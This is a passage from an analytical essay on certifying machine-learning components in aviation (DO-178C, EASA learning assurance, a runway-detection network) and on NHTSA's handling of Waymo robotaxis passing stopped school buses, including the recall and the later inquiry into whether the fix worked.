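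The developer can also state in advance which event would invalidate each safety claim. For floods, that could be a single car, occupied or empty, entering water it can't cross. The developer would then have to reexamine the claim after the first such event, without first debating whether the storm was exceptional.

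## Certifying aircraft systems that contain learned components

Aviation regulators leave less of the safety argument to the developer than car regulators do. The more harm a software failure would cause, the rarer they require it to be and the stricter the development process they require. This approach works well for hand-written code but is poorly suited to trained networks. Regulators in Europe and the United States are still deciding what evidence to accept for those networks.

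### How severity sets the rules

Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and judge how severe each failure would be. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how that severity determines both the allowed probability of the failure and the design assurance level, from A to E. The table gives the usual figures for airliners, which are stricter than those for small aircraft. The last column uses the 3/*r* rule to give the number of failure-free flight hours needed to demonstrate each rate with 95 per cent confidence.

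| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour | Level | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | D | – |
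| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | – |

A hundred aircraft flying day and night could collect 300,000 hours in about four months. Testing can't practically show the required rate at levels A and B, so the industry relies on disciplined development for software instead.

*DO-178C*, the standard that the American and European regulators, the FAA and EASA, both accept for airborne software, describes that discipline. Suppose engineers are writing an autothrottle rule like the one in the Turkish Airlines crash:

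1. They write a requirement for the software, such as "cut power when height is below 27 feet and the flaps are set for landing".
2. They break it into requirements detailed enough to code from.
3. They write the code and link every part of it to one of those requirements.
4. They test against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran.

At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the autothrottle rule: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

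Level D of DO-178C requires neither the link from requirements to code nor the coverage measurement. It has 26 objectives, compared with 62 at level C, which helps explain why researchers began with low-criticality systems in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022).

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Engineers can require a network to find the runway in a camera image, but they can't link that requirement to particular weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because no single weight has a meaning a person can read. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that test coverage also stops being informative. Every image exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

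The code that multiplies the weights is short and ordinary, and engineers can certify it under DO-178C. But that only shows that the computer does the multiplication correctly. It doesn't show that the weights are right, and they determine whether the system identifies something as a runway or a motorway.

A trained network also has a known error rate, which conventional development isn't designed to handle. A network that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every error caused a major failure, the network could make only one error in 3.6 billion images, and by the 3/*r* rule testers would need about 11 billion independent images to demonstrate that rate. No perception network is likely to meet that target alone, so the rest of the system has to make occasional errors harmless.

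### Learning assurance, with a runway finder as the example

EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements and also work on inputs that weren't in its training data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) arranges the activities in a W shape. Ordinary aircraft development is often drawn as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model.

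The authors work for EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera systems for aircraft. Daedalean also worked with the FAA on a system that guides a small aircraft to a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes that system. A neural network finds the runway in the image, conventional software uses the result to calculate the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the position over time. The calculations below use a simplified version of this system with invented figures.

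#### Define where the network must work

The team first turns the aircraft's requirements into requirements for the network. The camera in the conformal prediction example shows a 45-metre-wide runway as 30 pixels wide at 3 kilometres. If the estimated distance to the runway must be accurate to within 5 per cent, the network must measure that width to within 1.5 pixels.

The calculation works only if the software uses the runway's true width. A 30-metre runway 2 kilometres away also looks 30 pixels wide, so software set to a width of 45 metres would overestimate the distance by a kilometre. The listed operating conditions must therefore include runway width.

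For cars, "operational design domain" means the conditions in which the whole vehicle is designed to operate. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole aircraft system and "operational design domain" for the learned component, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The component's domain must be described in finer detail, including how often each condition occurs, because developers use it to decide which data to collect.

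The Daedalean flights show why the operating conditions for an aircraft and for its neural network can differ. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so on one flight in difficult conditions its images were darker than the scene looked to the people on board. "Daylight" might be an adequate condition for the aircraft, but the network's conditions also need to specify a range of image brightness.

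#### Specify and check the data

The team then collects images that cover the domain and has people mark the runway in them. EASA expects developers to set requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, and to check the data against them. If the marks are often off by 2 pixels, the team can't use those images to verify a 1.5-pixel requirement.

Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Six conditions, each divided into five ranges, make 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of ranges. A team could aim to cover every pair, but it might miss an error that occurs only when three or more conditions are present at once, as in the Waymo collision with a utility pole, which required four.

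Balduzzi and colleagues used both real and synthetic images and measured how much of the range of aircraft positions their data covered. They also measured how long the network's errors persisted, which affects how much evidence a recording provides. A three-minute approach at ten images a second yields 1,800 images. If errors typically last two seconds, those images provide only about as much evidence as 90 independent ones, and they all show the same runway in the same weather.

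#### Train the network and protect the test images

Before training, the team decides how to measure success, which designs to try and what rule it will use to choose among them. It trains the candidates on one set of images, compares them on a second and tests the chosen one on a third. All the images of one runway should go into the same set. Otherwise, a network may score well on the test by memorising the hangars beside that runway.

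Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test images can invalidate the performance guarantee. Suppose 20 networks each miss the runway in 1 per cent of images, and the team runs them all on the same 1,000 test images. Each should miss about 10, but by luck the best will typically miss only 5. If the team selects that network and reports its test result, it will state an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the true rate.

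#### Verify generalisation and robustness

*Generalisation* means performing as well on new images as on the ones used in development. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network could perform on new images. Under one general formula, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the true error rate is no more than √(ln 20 ÷ (2*n*)) above the rate measured on *n* independent test images. For 10,000 images, that margin is 1.2 percentage points.

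The formula is very cautious when errors are rare. If the network misses 10 of the 10,000 runways, the formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.3 per cent, while a calculation designed for rare events gives 0.17 per cent. Both methods require test images drawn from the same conditions as the images seen in service, much as conformal prediction does.

Even a miss rate of 0.17 per cent could mean about one miss a minute. The filter can make up for a single miss by predicting the aircraft's position from its recent motion, but it can't correct an error that lasts the whole approach. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore analysed the network, the filter and a detector for unfamiliar images as one system.

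*Robustness* means that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred parts of the runway image and measured how the network's output changed. This can show which features the network relies on. If blurring a nearby lake shifts the runway estimate more than blurring the runway's own edges, the network will probably do badly at an airport without a lake.

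#### Implement the network and verify it again

Engineers usually train neural networks on powerful processors with high-precision numbers. Aircraft computers are more limited, so engineers often round a network's numbers to 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. If they stored a runway edge's position across a 2,000-pixel image in 8 bits, each step would be nearly 8 pixels, more than a quarter of the runway's width in the image from 3 kilometres away.

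The team must verify the network again on the aircraft's own hardware, including its accuracy, running time and memory use. A separate check confirms that the team used the data correctly throughout. The team then uses ordinary system testing to check the system against the original requirements. If the team later changes the processor, it must determine which of these checks to repeat.

#### What the study showed

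In March 2021, Daedalean flew the system in Florida with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues report two flights and eighteen approaches, although the appendix shows results for twenty. They say the system performed well and that they understood the failures. According to a press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system found runways that were in its training data and others that weren't.

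That is promising, but even eighteen approaches without a failure would support only a claim of fewer than one failure in six. The study is more useful as a trial run of the certification process. It matches the steps to DO-178C's objectives and considers two uses of the system, pilot assistance and full autonomy. Its hazard analysis separates failures that the system reports from those it doesn't. A pilot who knows that the guidance has failed can abandon the landing, but wrong guidance without a warning is far more dangerous, especially with no pilot. The same network could therefore need a much higher assurance level in one aircraft than in another.

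### EASA's rules

EASA's four AI levels, from 0 for background analysis to 3 for advanced automation, describe how authority is divided between software and people. They are separate from the assurance levels, so a traffic detector that only advises a pilot is at AI Level 1 but may still need assurance level C.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, not binding rules |
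| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General requirements for AI Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March; responses awaited |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3 | Comments closed in August |
| Second rule proposal | Planned | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation | Not yet published |

EASA wrote this Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA), a draft rule, in response to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 108 connects the Act to existing aviation law. The NPA covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. As Ryan reported in September, the second proposal would adapt those general requirements to individual areas of aviation, so manufacturers don't yet have a final European rule for their kind of product.

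The June paper adds *reinforcement learning*, which trains software by trial and error with rewards for good results. Developers have no set of correct answers to check, so the steps for the runway finder don't transfer directly. *Symbolic AI* works from stated rules and knowledge, which makes it easier to trace. EASA describes the June paper as the last one planned under its current AI roadmap.

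In the meantime, EASA uses special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its policy, which is to accept at first only learned components that contain nothing at level A or B and that the developer has trained on labelled examples before installation.

EASA has also managed a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet these expectations. EASA tells developers what they must show but often not how to show it. Werner and colleagues, for example, had to devise their own method for defining a component's operating domain.

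### The joint standard

Industry and regulators are writing a standard that both EASA and the FAA could accept, as they do DO-178C. The European body EUROCAE is producing it as ED-324, jointly with the US-based SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

An earlier schedule, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026. By August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and had opened a public consultation. The number of comments suggests wide interest, but also that much remained unsettled six years after the committee began.

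The first issue is deliberately narrow:

- It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and air traffic management.
- It applies to networks trained on labelled examples and fixed before use.
- For aircraft, it stops at level C, and developers can't use it if their hazard assessment calls for more.
- It leaves out information security and human factors, which separate reports will address.

EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. A later issue of the standard should cover more techniques.

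The draft standard treats a network in service as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, but it defines correctness as meeting a performance threshold. If a runway detector is allowed to miss the runway in one of every 1,000 images, it can miss a runway and still count as correct. This is reasonable only if the aircraft's designers have planned for such misses, so the standard keeps the conventional hazard assessment.

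Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a network and wants more evaluation of the finished product. The agency has a point, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But evidence about the process complements tests of the finished network, which can't reveal very rare errors. Records of the data, for example, may show that a kind of runway is missing from both the training and test images.

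### The FAA's approach

EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 roadmap called for using existing certification processes wherever possible and starting with functions that could do little harm. It also gave "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, priority over "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

The roadmap set no detailed certification rules. Instead, the FAA agrees with each applicant on the necessary evidence in an *issue paper*. For a trained model, it expects requirements covering, for example, the expected error, the confidence in each output, sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. The applicant must then show that the installed system meets them.

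This lets applicants proceed before a standard exists, but a method agreed for one product may not suit the next. A manufacturer selling in both markets may also have to meet two sets of expectations. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two regulators agreed in June 2026 to regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and cockpit automation. The agreement does not commit them to accepting the same evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), released the same month, covers three years of research ending in September 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

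### What regulators have approved

The clearest approval so far covers a method for showing that a learned component complies with the rules. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. They agreed, in an approved issue paper, on how such evidence could satisfy the rules.

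Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can handle a network. One of them works for Collins, and they don't say whether any aircraft carries the product. The task was also unusually easy to verify. Engineers can run the original algorithm on the ground for any flight and compare its recommendation with the network's. A network that detects runways or other aircraft in camera images has no such algorithm to copy.

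Daedalean's traffic detector, a harder case, uses cameras to spot other aircraft. According to AIN (2025), the company is seeking level C approval for aeroplane and helicopter versions, which the FAA and EASA are reviewing together. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company hoped for approval by early 2025, but in October of that year AOPA, an association of private pilots, wrote that regulators had yet to certify any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

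According to an automated background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, an EASA official said that a traffic detector might be approved early in 2026. By late October, no approval had been publicly confirmed. There is therefore evidence of an agreed method at level D, but no confirmed certification of a learned component at level C or above.

### How far the existing rules can stretch

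The case for adapting the existing rules is strongest at levels C and D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study involving the Technical University of Munich, argues that a system for reading airport signs could meet level C by using two different networks. Conventional systems use the same approach, in which two sufficiently independent parts developed to level D can together support a level C function.

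As with any second channel, it is difficult to show that the two networks fail independently, since glare could make both misread the same sign. EASA also may not accept the argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the agency does not allow a network's level to be reduced merely because the network is part of a larger system.

For some functions, engineers can eliminate the uncertainty. The collision avoidance tables that Christensen and colleagues compress are finite, so a computer can compare the network's output with every entry. The network then saves memory, while a *safety net* of conventional data guarantees the right answer wherever the network is wrong. In run-time assurance, a conventional monitor can provide a similar guarantee for a network that controls the aircraft, but only if the monitor has reliable information about the surroundings.

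Camera perception at level A or B has no such solution yet. Its inputs are too varied to check one by one, and a false report can mislead a backup that relies on the same image. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level, because proofs, monitors and restrictive designs each meet only some of the objectives. The proofs for ACAS Xu, for example, covered the network's output but assumed its inputs were correct.

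Keeping a person in charge lowers a function's level, and most early projects depend on this. But EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot can ignore a poor suggestion about cruising altitude with little consequence, but has almost no time to notice a wrong runway position in fog a few seconds before touchdown. Regulators should therefore not give the system that supplies the runway position a lower level just because a pilot is aboard.

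The level C limit therefore seems right for networks that interpret images by themselves. It would be too strict as a permanent rule for every learned component, since a network whose answers engineers can check exhaustively poses a much smaller problem. A more promising way to certify a runway finder at a higher level is to add an independent source of position, such as a radio landing system, and conventional software that abandons the approach when the two positions disagree.

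## Watching systems in service and checking that fixes work

Testing and approval can't rule out rare errors, so regulators also have to find faults in service and check that the repairs work. In the United States, NHTSA does this for cars in up to four steps. Waymo's trouble with school buses has gone through three. The company repaired its software within weeks, but a year later NHTSA was still checking whether the repair had worked.

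### From first report to recall query

NHTSA checks crash reports, owners' complaints and news stories for signs of a defect. If it finds enough, it can begin the sequence below.

| Step | What happens | School-bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA asks the manufacturer for data and judges how widespread and dangerous the problem is | Opened 17 October 2025 |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA studies the scope, severity and cause in more depth | Skipped |
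| Recall | The manufacturer declares a safety defect and describes its remedy | Filed 10 December 2025 |
| Recall query | NHTSA checks whether the remedy works and covers enough vehicles | Opened 6 November 2026 |

Manufacturers often file a recall while NHTSA is still investigating, as Waymo did. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can make an initial decision that a defect exists, but it must then seek public comment and let the manufacturer dispute the finding. NHTSA (2026) made such a decision in April about air bag inflators whose ruptures had killed ten people.

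A recall query can grow into a larger investigation. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on engines that failed after a recall repair. Its *Loss of motive power due to engine failure post recall remedy* (2026) lists 36 complaints. By August, NHTSA had an engineering analysis open on the same subject, with 690 complaints.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, 23 days before it filed the recall. Most robotaxi recalls are also filed after the repair. Waymo had no customers to notify, and the filing mainly put the defect, the remedy and the completion date on public record.

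Waymo has argued that recall procedures don't suit software that changes continuously, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). That is a fair complaint about owner notices and repair schedules, but the public record a recall creates is useful however a company delivers its repair. Without a stated remedy and date, NHTSA would have had much less to compare later incidents with.

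### Cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm.

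NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation based on that one incident, which it had learned about from the news. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other such incidents had very likely happened.

Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of its software:

1. The software already had a feature to stop the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
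2. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This was a planning error, since the car had detected the bus and begun to respond to it. Engineers who tested the feature before August would have had no reason to suspect the fault, because it appeared only when someone changed the predictions.

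Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On the 30th, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November.

The violations continued. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet.

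The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo "disagreed", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would stop operating during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but still declined to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall covered 3,067 cars.

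### A different route to the same violation

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

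The recalled defect was in the software's decision to move the car out of the way. In this incident, the car waited for advice from an agent, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the software needed advice or why the agent made the mistake, but correcting the priority given to blocked vehicles would not have prevented either.

There were earlier signs of more than one cause. Atlanta's count of violations goes back to May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's recall report refers to "increased rates" of passing buses, which implies that its cars sometimes did so before. The company linked only 12 citations to the defect, although Austin alone had counted 19 violations, but this is weaker evidence than the other two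 signs because not every violation leads to a citation.

### Whether the remedy worked

The recall query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 cars. When NHTSA opened it, the agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the remedy. NHTSA is still assessing whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

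NHTSA's filing keeps the total number confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a small blog. The school districts' counts don't produce a majority by themselves:

| District | By mid-to-late November 2025 | Added by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 19 | 5 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 3 |

The January totals behind the last column, 24 and nine, come from School Transportation News and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. If NHTSA counted all 33 incidents, it must know of about 18 more that happened after the remedy date. Those could come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own monitoring.

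Even if most incidents came after that date, the problem didn't necessarily get worse, because the later period was much longer. Most of the 25 earlier incidents fell within about 13 school weeks. If 26 more happened over the next 35 school weeks, the weekly rate fell by about 60 per cent, even though the fleet grew. That would be an improvement, but a recall remedy is supposed to remove a defect, not just make it rarer.

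KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that by December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer was saying the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Too little time had passed for the Austin figures to show even an improvement. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week, then recorded five in roughly five school weeks. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer violations in that time.

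Waymo's later claim, that it has had no citations since March 2026, is stronger, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If cars in Austin were still committing one violation a week, 20 school weeks without any would be almost impossible. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and somebody acts on the recording, and the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect did not lead to one.

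The comparison with human drivers is also hard to check. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the Austin district had mailed drivers more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations are about 0.3 per cent of that. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.3 per cent of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Human drivers often break this law too. On 12 January, five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

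In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number and the software version in each incident, the agency could calculate violations per encounter before and after every update and see whether the rate fell.

### Why a fix can pass its tests and fail on the road

Waymo says it successfully validated the correction before releasing it, which can be true even if cars kept passing buses. Engineers usually test a correction on recordings of the failures that prompted it and on simulated variations of them. Those tests can show that the known mistake is fixed, but they can't rule out other mistakes that lead to the same result.

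Time also limits what a test can show. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Suppose they meet 3,000 and three of those encounters end in a violation, a rate of one in 1,000. By the 3/*r* rule, one week without a violation would be good evidence that the new software was better. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks of driving by the whole fleet. Waymo began installing the correction six days after its committee decided to deploy it, so any evidence of a very low rate must have come mostly from simulation.

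Simulation depends on knowing how school buses appear to the car. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin district in December, after the recall, to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that recognising the signals was part of the remaining problem, although the recall was for a defect in what the car did after recognising them.

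Testing the software alone would also miss errors by the remote staff. If cars request help at one bus in 20 and agents answer wrongly once in 100 requests, the combined system makes an error at one bus in 2,000, even if the driving software makes none of its own. Possible remedies include a clearer video feed, a second opinion, or a rule that the car stays stopped while it detects an extended stop arm.

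Developers could therefore treat the first weeks after an update as a further test. They could install the update on part of the fleet, compare those cars' violations per encounter with the rest of the fleet's, and decide beforehand what result would make them withdraw it. Because this error is so dangerous, cars still running the old software should avoid school buses during the comparison or carry a safety driver.

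### What crash reports leave out

Waymo's school-bus violations don't appear in NHTSA's crash data because no car hit anything. Since 2021, the agency's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of impact. It doesn't require reports of near misses or broken traffic laws. When NHTSA opened an earlier evaluation of Waymo in 2024, it had the company's collision reports but learned from public sources about cars that drove into oncoming lanes or construction zones.

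NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and carmakers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change as a way to make the industry more competitive. Critics said it would hide trends in malfunctions, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The longer deadline probably does little harm, but losing reports of crashes that only required towing is worse for anyone studying perception errors, because a car that hits a barrier without injuring anyone can have the same fault as one that kills its driver.

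The public files are also incomplete because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash, the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Without these details, outsiders can't connect a crash to a software update or tell whether the car braked for a phantom object or the driver braked manually.

Reporting also depends on whether a company finds out about a crash. A robotaxi operator monitors its own cars, while a carmaker may rely on data sent by the customer's car or on a complaint. A company whose cars transmit more data will report more crashes even if its cars don't crash more often. The count may still be incomplete, as Tesla's admission about its records in the low-visibility investigation shows.

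Tesla accounted for more than 800 of 1,040 crashes reported in one year, according to School Bus Fleet. This is little evidence of whether its system is more dangerous than others, because the order doesn't collect data on miles driven. If one company has 800 crashes in 4 billion miles and another has 40 in 20 million, the second has ten times the crash rate. Even rates can mislead when one fleet drives mostly on motorways and another in city centres, or when only one has drivers supervising.

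### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. In late 2025 it claimed that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo also describes the pedestrian figure as "twelve times fewer" crashes, which is equivalent because one-twelfth as many is about 92 per cent fewer.

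Analysts divide the number of crashes involving driverless cars by the miles those cars drive, then compare the result with a human crash rate estimated from police records and traffic data for the same areas. The human rate is harder to get right because people don't report many minor crashes to the police, whereas a robotaxi records almost every contact. Serious injuries are a better basis for comparison because police usually record them, but they are rare, so the estimate is less precise.

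In an invented example, human drivers would have had 22 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had two, a reduction of 91 per cent. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67 to 99 per cent. We could safely conclude that the robotaxis did better, but not that they were 11 times better.

Deaths are rarer still. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and at two million a week they would have reached about 240 million by November 2026. At the average American rate, there would be two or three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison even if Waymo's faster growth adds some miles.

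NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Understanding AI's review of serious crashes, in which other vehicles had often hit a Waymo from behind, also supports the claim. But that review used Waymo's own crash reports, so it checks the company's reasoning more than its data.

Another objection is that Waymo is compared with a city's average driver, who is less safe than a sober person in a new car with automatic braking. Waymo can also suspend service in a flood, while some people have to drive. These objections probably reduce Waymo's safety advantage without eliminating it, because the claimed difference is so large.

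Robotaxis with a good average safety record can still repeat a specific error. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and robotaxis have 20. If the robotaxis also pass 50 stopped school buses over that distance, and one such pass in 500 hits a child, the expected number of crashes rises from 20 to 20.1. Nobody would notice that increase in the statistics, although children at bus stops might be in more danger from the robotaxis than from other cars.

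The average does matter when deciding how to respond to the error. Taking every robotaxi off the road would push passengers into human-driven cars and, in this example, cause far more injuries than it prevented. Austin's request to stop for about eight hours each school day was narrower but would still have covered the busiest times. Waymo could have offered to keep its cars away from scheduled bus stops while children were boarding. It had accepted similar limits on flooded roads and freeways, and this one would have protected the children without depending on the unproven update.

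### What roads could borrow from aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The reports reveal problems that haven't yet caused an accident. Remote assistants and safety drivers could report mistakes through a similar system. The agent in Novi may have been careless, but if several agents reported that they couldn't see a bus's lights on their screens, the company would have a design fault to fix.

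Both sectors already have independent investigators. The NTSB can't compel companies to make changes, but companies, including airlines, typically adopt its recommendations, according to Lung and Carlson. Its investigations are slow compared with software updates. CBS News reported in January that the school-bus inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, and Waymo will have changed its software many times by then. Findings about how the company trains remote staff or validates updates should stay useful longer than findings about a particular release.

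Aviation regulators can also issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order that can require an inspection, a repair or a new procedure on every aircraft of a type before further flight. NHTSA has more difficulty imposing a repair on an unwilling manufacturer because its process is slower and allows comments and disputes. State permits are closer to a directive. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over construction-zone incidents, five months after the company's first recall for that problem. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

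A directive can order a remedy that proves inadequate. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the 737 MAX flight manual on handling the unwanted nose-down movement. The instructions did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash four months later. The FAA grounded the fleet only after that second crash, and kept it out of service until Boeing had changed the software and the agency had tested it.

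Robotaxi companies can install a repair faster than airlines can, but a faulty release spreads just as quickly. The most useful practice they could borrow from aviation is therefore to keep a restriction in place until someone other than the manufacturer has checked the repair. It would also help if companies shared information about hazards. A software fault in a Waymo car won't exist in a Zoox, but both encounter school buses, so recordings that revealed one company's error could be used to test the other's cars.
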